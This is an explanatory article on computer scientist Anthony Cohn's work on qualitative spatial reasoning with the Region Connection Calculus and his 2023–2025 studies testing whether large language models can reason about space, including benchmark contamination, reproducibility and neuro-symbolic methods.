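# Anthony Cohn on whether large language models reason

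## Cohn's field before chatbots: reasoning about space with logic

Anthony (Tony) Cohn is a British computer scientist who works on getting computers to reason about space. Since 2023 he has also tested whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do this kind of reasoning or only repeat patterns from the text they learned from. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Cohn, 2024), he took his PhD at the University of Essex in 1983, lectured at Warwick through the 1980s, moved to Leeds in 1990 and has been Professor of Automated Reasoning there since 1996. With David Randell and Zhan Cui he wrote the 1992 paper that introduced the Region Connection Calculus (RCC), a logic for describing how regions of space touch, overlap and contain one another. The paper won a Test-of-Time award in 2020 from KR, a conference on knowledge representation. His University of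 Leeds staff profile, *Professor Anthony (Tony) G Cohn, FREng, FLSW, CEng, CITP*, describes the evaluation of AI systems, particularly language models, as a major focus of his work. He has done much of this work on a half-time secondment to the Alan Turing Institute in London as its Foundation Models Lead, a post his CV dates from 2023 to 2026. The CV also lists a £288,000 grant for evaluating the commonsense reasoning of language models.

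Commonsense reasoning means drawing the everyday conclusions that people draw without special training, and a great deal of it concerns space. Bennett and Cohn (2021), in *Automated Commonsense Spatial Reasoning*, point out that most of the problems on one published list of commonsense challenges rely crucially on spatial information. In one famous puzzle, a trophy would not fit in a case because "it" was too big, and the reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the case. People can solve this without measuring anything, but they need to know something about containers and what goes in them.

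That is roughly why researchers in Cohn's field describe space with relations instead of measurements. People do the same in ordinary language. They say that the keys are in the drawer or that the shed touches the fence, and they rarely give coordinates. Bennett and Cohn add that most researchers regard reasoning with numbers as mathematics rather than common sense. This choice led to a field called qualitative spatial reasoning, whose researchers have built dozens of small formal systems for direction, size, distance, shape and containment. RCC-8, the version of the Region Connection Calculus with eight relations, is probably the best known.

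### The eight relations of RCC-8

RCC-8 describes regions, such as a lake, a county or the space that a parcel fills. It ignores their size and shape and records only whether and how two of them meet. Its one basic notion is that x *connects with* y, meaning that they touch or overlap. It then defines x as part of y if everything that connects with x also connects with y. RCC-8 uses connection and parthood to define eight relations between regions.

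| Relation | What it means | Converse |
|---|---|---|
| DC (disconnected) | x and y share nothing and do not touch | DC |
| EC (externally connected) | x and y touch at a boundary but share no interior | EC |
| PO (partially overlapping) | x and y share a part, but neither is part of the other | PO |
| TPP (tangential proper part) | x is inside y and touches y's boundary | TPPi |
| NTPP (non-tangential proper part) | x is inside y and does not touch y's boundary | NTPPi |
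| TPPi | y is inside x and touches x's boundary | TPP |
| NTPPi | y is inside x and does not touch x's boundary | NTPP |
| EQ (equal) | x and y are the same region | EQ |

Exactly one of the eight relations holds between any two regions. This matters for testing because every question about a pair of regions then has a definite answer, even if the answer is sometimes that any of three relations is possible.

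### Converse, composition and conceptual neighbours

Researchers usually ask three things of a system like this. The easiest is to find the converse, which is how y relates to x, given how x relates to y. The last column of the table lists the converses. Four of the relations are their own converses, and the other four form two pairs.

Composition, which is harder, means working out which relations between x and z are possible, given how x relates to y and how y relates to z. Suppose that x is disconnected from y, written DC(x,y), and that y contains z without z touching y's boundary, written NTPPi(y,z). Since z is part of y, anything that connects with z also connects with y. But x does not connect with y, so it cannot connect with z, and the only possible relation between x and z is DC. For example, a ship that is not touching an island cannot be touching a lake in the middle of the island.

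If x is disconnected from y and y is disconnected from z, all eight relations between x and z remain possible, because each fact relates only one of them to y. For example, y could be a small circle on the left of a sheet of paper, with x and z well over to the right, both disconnected from y. There, x and z could be separate circles (DC), touch from outside (EC) or cross (PO). Circle x could lie inside z, either against the edge (TPP) or clear of it (NTPP), and z could lie inside x in the same two ways (TPPi and NTPPi). They could also be the same circle (EQ).

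Small changes in the premises can change the answer a lot. If x is still disconnected from y, but y lies strictly inside z instead of the other way round, the second premise becomes NTPP(y,z). The full composition table in Cohn (2023), *An Evaluation of ChatGPT-4's Qualitative Spatial Reasoning Capabilities in RCC-8*, lists five possible relations between x and z for this case: DC, EC, PO, TPP and NTPP. The other three are impossible because x would include all of z, and therefore y as well. The original premise, NTPPi(y,z), differs only by the letter "i" but allows just one relation. Anyone who confuses a relation with its converse will therefore get such questions wrong, even if the rest of their reasoning is sound.

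The full table has eight rows and eight columns, so it has 64 entries. Fifteen of them involve EQ and are trivial, because if x and y are the same region, x relates to z as y does. Of the other 49, only three allow all eight relations between x and z.

The remaining task concerns conceptual neighbours, which are relations that can directly follow one another as the regions move, grow, shrink or bend continuously. Two disconnected regions must touch before they can overlap, so DC and EC are neighbours, as are EC and PO, but DC and PO are not. Less obviously, EQ and NTPP are neighbours. If two identical discs coincide and one shrinks evenly towards its centre, at every moment after the start it lies strictly inside the other without touching the edge. Reversing the change shows that the link also holds in the other direction, as it must for any pair of neighbours. Bennett and Cohn note that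 a program can follow such links to predict what might happen next in a scene.

### What a logic program can and cannot do

Once somebody has worked out the composition table, a computer can apply it by lookup alone. Suppose a pond lies strictly inside a park, the park lies strictly inside a city, and the city is disconnected from an airport. The table entry for NTPP followed by NTPP is NTPP, so the pond is strictly inside the city. The entry for NTPP followed by DC is DC, so the pond is disconnected from the airport. Where two chains of facts lead to the same pair of regions, the program keeps only the relations that both chains allow. If none are left, the facts contradict one another.

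Cohn and Blackwell (2026) say in *QSTRBench* that a program in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, could answer questions of this kind quickly and accurately, with the same result each time. Two existing toolkits, GQR and SparQ, would correctly answer every converse, composition and neighbour question in the paper's collection. But someone or something must first translate each question into the notation that the toolkit accepts. A Prolog program cannot handle a question that a user phrases differently. For example, it cannot use "The pond is in the middle of the park" until someone has turned the sentence into NTPP(pond, park).

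Cohn saw this as more than an inconvenience that a better front end could fix, and he and his Leeds colleague Brandon Bennett explained why in a chapter published in 2021.

### Why logic had not solved common sense

In the chapter, subtitled *Still a Huge Challenge*, Bennett and Cohn assess thirty years of work, much of it from Leeds. They write that the most anyone can claim is that formal systems can simulate "some fragment of human commonsense reasoning". They name seven obstacles, beginning with the lack of any precise account of what commonsense reasoning is. Most of the others arise because a tidy set of relations doesn't match how people actually talk and think about space.

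Ambiguity is the clearest case. Amniotic fluid surrounds an embryo, a membrane surrounds a cell, a wall surrounds a garden and guards surround a building. "Surround" describes a different spatial relation in each example, and a program has to pick the right one before it can infer anything. "Contains" is also ambiguous. A bottle contains wine, which sits in its cavity, while the wine contains alcohol as an ingredient. A translator that always turned "contains" into NTPPi would be wrong about the glass and the wine, which at most touch. Bennett and other colleagues had earlier looked up each use of "contain", "enclose" and "surround" in a large biology textbook. They needed around 15 geometric conditions to cover the three words, with considerable overlap between them.

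Bennett and Cohn show that a seemingly obvious inference, from "x is above y" and "y is above z" to "x is above z", fails on a natural reading of "above". Suppose a lamp hangs over the left end of a long table and a shoe lies under the right end. The lamp is above the table and the table is above the shoe, but the lamp is only higher than the shoe, and few people would say that it hangs above it. One can define a stricter relation for which the inference is valid, but English speakers do not keep to that definition when they use the word.

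A larger vocabulary would not settle the matter either, because people can describe an unlimited number of relations. One region may have two lobes that poke into two cavities of another region, or three lobes in three cavities, and so on. Bennett and Cohn therefore doubt that anyone can list spatial relations in one ever finer classification. They suggest a short list of basic relations and an open-ended set of definitions built from them. Even the region that a solid object occupies is hard to define. Its atoms are scattered thinly through space, so its shape depends on how large a gap one agrees to fill in.

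Speakers also leave much unsaid. In one of the chapter's examples, a girl hides behind the curtains but is visible through the window from the front of the house, and a policeman in the garden sees her but not the lion in the living room. A reader follows this easily, but a program would need to know where curtains, windows and gardens usually are, and to shift between several points of view that the sentences never spell out. The long-running CYC project tried to write down such background knowledge by hand and was still unfinished after several decades. People also assume, until they learn otherwise, that a space is empty or that a small object will go through a gap between two large ones. Standard logic does not allow a conclusion to be withdrawn when a premise is added. Other logics do, but Bennett and Cohn found relatively little work on specifically spatial versions of them.

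Bennett and Cohn are less worried about the amount of computation required, which is probably the first obstacle a computer scientist would name. Many spatial reasoning problems are intractable, and some are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every instance. But these results concern large networks of facts in a very limited set of relations, while people in everyday life reason quickly from a handful of facts in a rich vocabulary. Bennett and Cohn conclude that existing algorithms seem to be doing something very different from common sense. This matters when RCC-8 is used to test common sense. Filling in a composition table also involves exhaustive reasoning with very few relations, so a system could complete the whole table and still not understand the story about the lion.

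Still, Bennett and Cohn thought language was the most accessible way to approach the problem. They wrote that a large part of it would be solved if a computer could draw inferences from ordinary text that people judged broadly correct. They had in mind a logical system with many additional mechanisms.

### A different kind of candidate

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text to produce text in response to what a user types (the prompt). Unlike the logic program, it works without being given a composition table or a definition of "inside". It also readily accepts free wording, which the logic program can't handle, and people can judge its answers in the way that Bennett and Cohn proposed.

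A language model is still an odd candidate for reasoning about space. Cohn and Blackwell describe human spatial reasoning as fundamentally grounded in the real world of two or three dimensions, which people see and handle. A model trained only on text has no such experience. Its training text probably does include descriptions of RCC-8, however. Cohn pointed out in 2023 that the text was likely to include the large research literature on qualitative spatial reasoning, which might help a model to answer. He also thought that the most useful parts might be hard to learn from, because authors tend to put the actual inferences in tables (and, as he and Blackwell later added, in diagrams).

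This makes a language model's correct answer hard to interpret. When GQR finds that DC followed by NTPPi gives DC, researchers know how it reached that result. A language model that gives the same answer may have worked it out from the meanings of the relations, or it may have been trained on a paper by Cohn that contains the answer or something close to it. So when Cohn began testing language models on such questions in 2023, he had to find ways to distinguish the two.

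## 2023: dialogues with ChatGPT and a first verdict

Cohn first tested the models in February and March 2023, with José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València, by talking to them and asking follow-up questions until an answer went wrong. In *Dialectical language model evaluation*, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo (2023) call this method dialectical evaluation and liken it to an interview or an oral exam. They used it to look for where a model's spatial common sense fails, rather than to give the model an overall score.

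### The case against fixed benchmarks

Researchers usually test a language model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report the percentage it gets right. By early 2023 the models were scoring well on several common-sense benchmarks. One was the Winograd Schema Challenge, the collection of pronoun puzzles that includes the one about the trophy and the case.

Cohn and Hernández-Orallo doubted that such scores meant much, mainly because of contamination, which occurs when the questions or their answers are in the text that a model learned from. They write that many benchmarks had already appeared in such text word for word. Researchers can write new questions, but new models were appearing too often for that to be practical. Multiple choice makes the problem worse because the options include the right answer. An average can also hide a model's failures on some questions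 if it gets many more right by some shortcut.

One of the replies they collected from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, shows why contamination is a worry. Asked what "it" referred to when the trophy was too big for the case, Bard correctly named the trophy, added that the sentence was a Winograd schema, and explained where the name came from. But it justified the answer by calling the trophy the only noun "big enough to fit in the case", and it had already got the "too small" version wrong. Bard had evidently learned from text about this test, but it still did not understand why a trophy might not fit in a case.

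### Why a failure counts for more than a success

Cohn and Hernández-Orallo therefore write that, if one assumes contamination exists, failures are informative and successes should not carry the same weight. A model may have memorised a right answer, but a wrong answer to an easy question is evidence against the claim that it has the ability in general.

The psychologist Tomer Ullman, whose work they cite, had made a similar argument two months earlier in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He imagines a machine that answers a hundred questions like 3 × 7 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score would be above 99%, but the sensible conclusion is that it never learned to multiply. Ullman found something like this in GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. In one story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn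 labeled "chocolate", and the model correctly predicted that she would believe it held chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%.

The rule has limits, though, because a failure shows that a model lacks something but not what it lacks. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-container story step by step. They concluded that models often fail because they don't infer that a person who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. A model that lacks this common sense about seeing might still be able to reason about beliefs if the missing inference were supplied.

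The dialogues also can't be used to estimate how often a model fails, because Cohn and Hernández-Orallo were openly looking for failures. The models gave different replies to the same question in different sessions, which the two researchers considered an advantage for anyone seeking a refutation. They also found that a later question sometimes got a better answer in a new conversation, but they reported the answers from the single long conversation.

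### The bookcase and the car keys

To see whether the trophy problem was a one-off, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo made up a similar sentence: "The book couldn't stand upright in the bookcase because it was too small." They asked GPT-3.5 what "it" referred to, expecting the bookcase. The model answered that it was the book, which was too small to fit properly. When they asked why, the model gave only a grammatical reason, that "it" refers to the subject of the sentence. They then asked whether a pronoun always refers to the subject, and the model correctly answered no.

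Next they suggested directly that the book would fail to fit only if it was too big. GPT-3.5 agreed, apologised, and answered that the sentence should be read to mean that the book was too big. But when they repeated the original sentence in the same conversation, GPT-3.5 again answered that "it" was the book, which was too small to fit.

The example is ambiguous because a very small book might fall over instead of standing upright, as Cohn and Hernández-Orallo concede in a footnote. They still marked GPT-3.5 wrong because its explanation was about fitting, and a book can't be too small to fit. GPT-4, OpenAI's newer model, also named the book, but when they challenged it, its explanation was that a short or thin book might lean or topple. They objected that they had been talking only about fitting and gave it half marks. That seems a little harsh, since the original sentence is about standing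 upright and doesn't mention fitting. GPT-3.5's return to an explanation it had just given up is stronger evidence against that model.

The second dialogue is about keeping track of things out of sight. Mary has breakfast with John, leaves the car keys on the table and goes for a walk. John pockets the keys while she is away. GPT-3.5 was asked where Mary would expect to find them, and it answered that she would expect them to be on the table because she had no reason to think anyone had moved them. This was right, but the story closely resembles a classic psychological test of false beliefs, so the model's training data could have included many like it.

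Cohn and Hernández-Orallo then changed the story so that when Mary comes back, the car is not in the drive and John is out. Most people would guess that John has taken the car and therefore has the keys. GPT-3.5 did not connect the missing car with the missing keys. It suggested that Mary would look on a hook, in a drawer or in a purse, and added that she might be able to drive the car if she had a spare set, even though the car was gone.

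Both versions of GPT-4 that Cohn and Hernández-Orallo tried passed this test, answering that Mary would expect John to have the keys. The two dialogues are therefore better evidence about GPT-3.5 than about language models in general. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo mostly quote GPT-3.5 because it made more mistakes and so illustrated the method best.

### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard compared

They put most of the same questions to five systems: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each on the ChatGPT website and through OpenAI's developer interface, and Bard. They marked answers and explanations separately, because one was often right when the other was wrong. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that a capital N turned through 90 degrees looks like a Z, but described an N as two diagonal lines meeting at a right angle.

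| System | Fully correct answers | Fully correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ChatGPT website | 19 | 14 |
| GPT-3.5, developer interface | 19 | 12 |
| GPT-4, ChatGPT website | 30 | 22 |
| GPT-4, developer interface | 30 | 30 |
| Bard | 30 | 17 |

These totals cannot be turned into percentages. The full results have 47 rows, but Cohn and Hernández-Orallo skipped some follow-ups that an earlier answer had made pointless, and some short replies had no explanation to mark. The two researchers also describe the marks as their subjective opinion.

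Still, the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is large. GPT-3.5 on the website answered that one could move a larger circle entirely inside a smaller one, and that a ship's anchor chain is a continuous loop. GPT-4 got both right, as well as the original trophy sentence. Bard's answers were as good as GPT-4's, but its explanations were worse. One of them was that "it" could not mean the case because a case is not a living thing, which is equally true of a trophy.

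The method is slow because a person has to read every reply and think of the next question. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo considered preparing trees of questions in advance but thought the replies would be very hard to anticipate. In the abstract of a talk, *Evaluating the Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Cohn (2024) still listed dialogues as one of three approaches, alongside fixed benchmarks and artificial worlds in which the right answer is easy to determine.

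### Publishing results question by question

Most people who want to know whether to trust an AI system rely on figures published by its developers or other researchers, rather than on long conversations with it. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* that month, is about what those figures leave out. Cohn, Hernández-Orallo and Ullman were among its sixteen authors. It gives the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. That figure did not show that the system misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin only 0.8% of the time.

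Averages over many different tasks are harder still to interpret. The BIG-bench benchmark combined more than 200 tasks into one score, in which understanding sports counted for as much as reasoning about causes. A system that beats people on average may also fail on cases that people get right. One system for breast cancer screening did better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six caught.

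Burnell and colleagues therefore asked researchers to break results down by the features of a problem that might affect performance, and to design benchmarks that vary those features systematically. They also wanted researchers to publish every system's result on every test question, along with information about the question, so that anyone could look for patterns the original researchers had missed. According to an earlier analysis they cite, only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full. They admit that labelling questions takes a lot of work, and that people who divide the data into small enough groups may find patterns that are due to chance.

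Cohn gave a more practical reason in *More transparency needed about merits of AI*, a University of Leeds press release about the article. He said many claims about AI performance were exaggerated and warned that people "could end up trusting a system when they shouldn't". He had followed the advice in his paper with Hernández-Orallo, which scores the replies one by one and prints the conversations in an appendix.

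### ChatGPT-4 and the composition table

The dialogues had covered many kinds of spatial problem, but none thoroughly. In September 2023 Cohn published a narrower, more exhaustive test, in which he asked ChatGPT-4 for the RCC-8 composition table. He chose the model because GPT-4 had done best in the dialogues. In the opening prompt he defined the eight relations and told the model that more than one might be possible. He then asked about one pair of relations at a time, omitting the trivial cases with EQ, for a total of 49 questions.

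The first was about two disconnected pairs. If x is DC to y and y is DC to z, all eight relations are possible between x and z. ChatGPT-4 listed only DC and EC. Its explanation was that any closer relation would connect x and z "through y", although the premises do not require y to be involved.

Cohn scored each of the eight relations in each answer separately, giving credit for including a possible relation or leaving out an impossible one. ChatGPT-4 judged 71.94% of the 392 cases correctly, but it got only 11 of the 49 cells entirely right, since one mistake makes a whole cell wrong. For DC followed by NTPPi, for example, it answered DC or EC, which would mean that a ship clear of an island might still touch a lake in the middle of it. That answer scores seven out of eight, but the error makes it unreliable in a chain of reasoning.

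Cohn rightly calls the result clearly much better than chance, but the scoring is generous. Only 178 of the 392 possibilities are in the correct table, so a program that rejected every relation would score about 55% without getting a single cell right.

He then repeated the test with anonymised relations, to see how much the model relied on what it had read about RCC-8. He put an X in front of each name and removed the sentence that identified the calculus. The score fell to 67.09%, but Cohn could not tell whether the anonymisation or the randomness of the model's replies had caused the drop. The anonymisation was also weak, because ChatGPT-4 could apparently break the new names into their parts. When he mistyped one, it suggested the name he had meant.

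In another experiment he asked for the single relation that the model preferred in each case, and compared its choices with those of German and Mongolian speakers in an earlier psychological study. ChatGPT-4 agreed with the overall human preference in 20 of the 49 cases, and in 24 with the names disguised. In seven cases under the usual names it preferred a relation that was impossible, as the human subjects also sometimes did. Several of these errors came from confusing a relation with its converse. Given that x contains y and y contains z, touching the boundary each time, it correctly worked out that z was part of x and then gave its answer as TPP(x,z), which means that x is part of z. (Converses have since become much easier for language models: 25 of the 33 that Cohn and Blackwell tested for their 2026 benchmark got every RCC-8 converse question right.)

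### Links in one direction only

ChatGPT-4 did much better on conceptual neighbours. For each relation, Cohn asked which others could come immediately next. Counting each direction separately, there are 56 possible links, and the model made only five errors. It missed the links from EQ to NTPP and NTPPi, and added false ones from NTPP to PO, from NTPPi to PO, and from PO to DC.

Links between neighbours always hold in both directions, but in all five of its errors ChatGPT-4 got one direction wrong and the other right. For example, it correctly listed EQ as a neighbour of NTPP, then left out NTPP when Cohn asked about EQ. Cohn concluded that it was unable to infer one direction from the other. Reasoning from the idea of continuous change should have revealed the conflict, and so should comparing the answers with each other.

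With the names disguised, the number of errors rose only to six, and most were different from the earlier ones. Cohn offered two explanations, which his experiment could not distinguish. Either the disguise had not worked, or the model's training text had not mattered much and it was reasoning from first principles, "if not always correctly".

### The verdict in 2023

Cohn's conclusions at this stage were sceptical but qualified. In April he and Hernández-Orallo wrote that the systems often gave wrong answers or showed fundamental misunderstandings. They quoted the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, who in 2021 had described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. But they called it "still an open question" whether real reasoning abilities could emerge from such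 a mechanism, given enough training data. They also saw some progress in the more advanced models.

In a September footnote, Cohn again compared language models to parrots, writing that they "might be regarded" as such and that, if so, their trouble with strict deduction was no surprise. In the main text he credited ChatGPT-4 with "a reasonable facility" for computing compositions. He thought that better prompts or further training might help, but probably not enough to match a logic program. He predicted that language models would keep struggling with more complex spatial tasks, "at least for the foreseeable future".

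The evidence for these conclusions was limited. Cohn and Blackwell (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?*, later pointed out that the September study had tested only ChatGPT-4 and had not repeated its questions. We can't tell from a single run whether 71.94% was typical or whether a second attempt would have filled in the same 11 cells. The dialogues also gave some reason to be cautious about the forecast, since GPT-4 had already corrected many of GPT-3.5's mistakes.

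Cohn acknowledged that the composition table is hard for people too, and he was not surprised that ChatGPT-4 fell short of a perfect score. People building the table naturally use pencil and paper, while the model had to work in words alone. He still thought the test was fair, because one can ask whether a model gets the right answer even where many people would not. But a model that fails to complete the table may only be failing at something most people also find difficult, so the 11 cells are weaker evidence about common sense than the mistake over Mary's keys.

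## 2024: repeated tests, and two proposed remedies

In November 2024 Cohn and Blackwell repeated the 2023 RCC-8 test with six models instead of one, and asked each question 30 times, always in a new conversation. The questions again covered compositions, preferred compositions and conceptual neighbours. Their motive was partly practical, because researchers mostly work out composition tables by hand, and a language model that could do this reliably would save them a lot of work on new calculi.

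They also disguised the anonymised relations better than in 2023, when Cohn had only put an X in front of each name. This time ChatGPT made up eight words, such as "narkil" for EC and "zorpin" for TPP, and the disguised prompts did not mention RCC-8. One of the words, "fablon", turned out to be the name of a real sticky-backed material. The prompts still explained in English what each relation meant, so they gave enough information to a model that could reason from the definitions.

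The scoring was stricter too. Cohn and Blackwell divided the number of relations that an answer shared with the correct set by the number that appeared in either. If only DC is possible and a model answers "DC or EC", it scores one half, compared with seven eighths under the 2023 method. A program that rejected every relation would now score zero instead of 55%.

| Model | Composition, usual names | Composition, invented names | Neighbours, usual names | Neighbours, invented names | All experiments |
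|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Guessing | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

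The last column also includes the experiments on preferred compositions. Every model beat guessing overall, but Cohn and Blackwell concluded that none did particularly well. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 35% of its composition answers completely right, and GPT-3.5 Turbo got 3%. GPT-4o came out a month after GPT-4 Turbo but scored lower overall.

On preferred compositions, Claude's usual choice matched the most common human choice in 21 of 37 cases and was impossible in two. GPT-3.5 Turbo's usual choice matched in 18 cases but was impossible in 17, so agreement with people is a poor guide to whether a model has understood the question.

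### Names or meanings?

All six models did worse at composition when the names were invented, and all but Claude did worse on neighbours. Cohn and Blackwell wrote that the drop on neighbours suggested "more of a 'parrot'" than a reasoner. But they added that the literature probably seldom states the RCC-8 neighbours in words, which would have left the models little text to parrot.

The scores may also have dropped because eight unfamiliar words are harder to keep apart than eight abbreviations that hint at their meanings. A person working from the same definitions would probably make more mistakes too. The test can't separate this difficulty from reliance on memory. But Claude scored 0.58 on composition with invented names, nearly twice the guessing rate, so it was not just recalling a published table by its labels. There is no such evidence for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which fell below the guessing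 rate.

The models also repeated an error from 2023. TPP and its converse TPPi appear equally often in the correct table, but Claude gave TPP 574 times and TPPi 404 times, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave TPP 466 times and TPPi 124 times. Working from the definitions would give no reason to favour one over the other.

Cohn and Blackwell repeated Cohn's forecast from 2023, including his doubt that better prompts or further training would let the models match a logic program.

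### Why one run is not enough

Asking a model a question only once can miss mistakes. When Cohn and Blackwell repeatedly asked Claude about two disconnected pairs, its first answer correctly listed all eight relations. Its thirteenth correctly explained that all eight were possible, but wrote two of them the wrong way round and scored 0.75.

Answers vary because a language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally picking each token partly at random from the probable ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most probable token, and so give the same answer to the same question.

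In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) could not find settings that made all six of their models give consistent answers. This is probably because companies run their models on many processors at once. The order in which the processors finish can vary, and so can the way they round numbers, which may be enough to change which of two nearly equally likely tokens a model picks. The one model that the researchers ran on their own computer, a small version of Llama 3, gave identical answers once they fixed its seed, the number from which the random choices start.

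They recommend reporting a prediction interval with every score. This is the range in which the average of a future batch of runs should fall, with a probability of 95%. For n runs now and n runs later, it is

average ± t × s × √(2/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores from run to run and t is a standard statistical factor that shrinks as n grows. With three runs t is about 4.3, so the whole interval is one percentage point wide if s is about 0.14 points. With 30 runs, s can be nearly seven times as large for the same width.

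Blackwell and colleagues tried this on two sets of questions about compass directions, one of 100 questions and one of 5,760. With the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, they rarely needed more than three runs to narrow the interval to one point. With the default settings, two models had not reached that width on the short set after 30 runs. Changing the settings also raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the long set from 0.55 to 0.59, which is more than the gap between some neighbouring models on a typical league table.

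Repeats only deal with this kind of noise, though. A model that has memorised an answer may give it 30 times out of 30, so a narrow interval is no evidence that the model reasoned.

### Models behind a company's interface

In the same experiments, Blackwell and colleagues ran nominally the same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through Microsoft's interface and 90 times through OpenAI's. Its average score was 0.833 on one and 0.840 on the other. The difference is tiny but probably not due to chance (p = 0.013), and outsiders cannot inspect either service to find the cause.

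Cohn had already worked on this problem with eight co-authors. Their paper, *Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2023), argues that models available only through a company's website or programming interface are hard to test properly. The company can replace a model without much notice, or withdraw it. For example, OpenAI removed an older version of GPT-3.5 from its list in May 2023, and after that nobody could repeat an experiment on it. Outsiders also can't search the training data for the test questions.

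Testing a model on new questions can itself cause contamination, because many companies reserve the right to train on what users type, and the questions may end up in a later model's training data. La Malfa and colleagues call this user contamination. Cohn and Blackwell encrypted the questions and answers they put online to stop companies from collecting them automatically, but they still had to send the questions to the models. They pointed out that if a closed model later improved, they would not know whether it had got better at reasoning or had been trained on the test questions.

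La Malfa and colleagues suggest a registry in which researchers could check whether particular test questions were in a model's training data without seeing the rest of the data. They also consider making companies keep old versions of their models available, but note that old versions may have security flaws that newer ones fix. Both ideas need the companies' cooperation. Researchers could avoid much of the problem by testing only models they can download and keep, but then they would miss most of the best models. In the 2024 RCC-8 study, the only downloadable model, Llama 3 70B, came fifth out of six.

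Cohn was still making both points in early 2025. AISB, a British AI society, announced his 30 January talk in *Spotlight Seminar on AI*. In the abstract, he describes the models as "rather better than chance" at commonsense reasoning. He adds that they still struggle with many questions, including those about directions and topological relations, and that closed models pose particular problems for testing.

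### Letting a logic program do the reasoning

Cohn also looked for ways to get better answers. The first was a neuro-symbolic approach, in which a language model translates a problem into logical notation and a logic program solves it. In principle, this is a sensible division of work, since each part does what the other is bad at.

Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried it on StepGame, a benchmark that other researchers had published in 2022. A StepGame problem is a short story about letters on a grid, such as "J is at O's 6 o'clock", followed by a question about the relative position of two of the letters. The sentences are jumbled, and answering takes up to ten steps.

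Li and colleagues first had to repair StepGame. Its creators had generated its sentences from 214 templates written by crowdworkers, and 14 of these were wrong. Some reversed left and right, so the story contradicted the official answer that earlier researchers had used to score models. Longer problems were more likely to contain a faulty sentence because they use more sentences. In the version without distracting extra facts, about 8% of one-step problems contained one, compared with 54% of ten-step problems. Li and colleagues corrected the templates where they could and removed sentences based on the four they could not fix.

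The solving method came from Yang, Ishay and Lee, who had published it in 2023. It works as follows:

1. The language model turns each sentence into a fact. "J is at O's 6 o'clock" becomes below("J", "O").
2. It turns the question into a query about two letters.
3. The logic program treats each relation as a move on the grid. "Right" is one square to the right, and "above" is one square up.
4. The program adds up the moves that connect the two letters and reads off the answer. If A is to the right of B and B is above C, then A is one square right and one square up from C, so it is to the upper right.

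Davinci, a version of GPT-3, solved 77% of one-step problems and 22% of ten-step problems on the repaired test by itself. With the logic program, it solved 998 out of 1,000 across all lengths. Both errors came from sentences that placed one letter between the 2 and 3 o'clock positions relative to another, which Davinci translated as "right" instead of "upper right". Yang, Ishay and Lee had reported only about 90% with the same method, and errors in the benchmark evidently caused much of the shortfall.

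The results depend heavily on the quality of the translator. Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model, scored between 42% and 67% with the same logic program. Li and colleagues got a perfect score only by replacing the language model with a program that matched each sentence to its template, which requires having the list of templates. StepGame's English is far simpler than ordinary English. It has no ambiguity like that of "surround", for which Bennett and Cohn described four meanings, and Li and colleagues asked for more natural problems.

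They also tried to make the models reason better without a logic program. GPT-4 alone solved 100% of one-step problems but only 25% of ten-step ones, although they tested it on only 20 problems of each length. When they prompted it to find the next relevant sentence, restate it simply and work out the coordinates, it solved 65% of the ten-step problems. Then they had GPT-4 propose several ways to continue the chain of letters and rate which of them could still reach the target, while an ordinary program kept track of the search. This raised the score to 95%. Apparently GPT-4 handled the spatial steps well enough and mainly had trouble putting the sentences in order.

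### When translation errors add up

*DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), which Cohn co-authored, tested the limits of the neuro-symbolic approach on generated grid stories that needed up to 100 steps. Each story follows a path that never visits the same square twice, which rules out the shortcuts that made some of StepGame's "ten-step" problems easier than they looked. A logic program given perfect translations solved every story, so any errors had to come from the language models.

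Without the logic program, GPT-4o solved 99% of one-step problems and 21% of ten-step problems. With it, GPT-4o solved about 90% of the ten-step problems. But at 100 steps its accuracy fell to about 20%, and the seven models that McPheat and colleagues tried as translators scored between 10% and 50%. Some of them swapped the two objects, writing left(B, A) for "A is to the left of B". They also left out sentences, invented facts, or omitted a punctuation mark that the logic program required.

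Length is a problem because the chance of at least one translation error grows with each statement. Suppose a model translates each statement correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. It will get all of 10 statements right about 90% of the time, but all of 100 only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). In a story where every fact is needed, one missing statement makes the question unanswerable.

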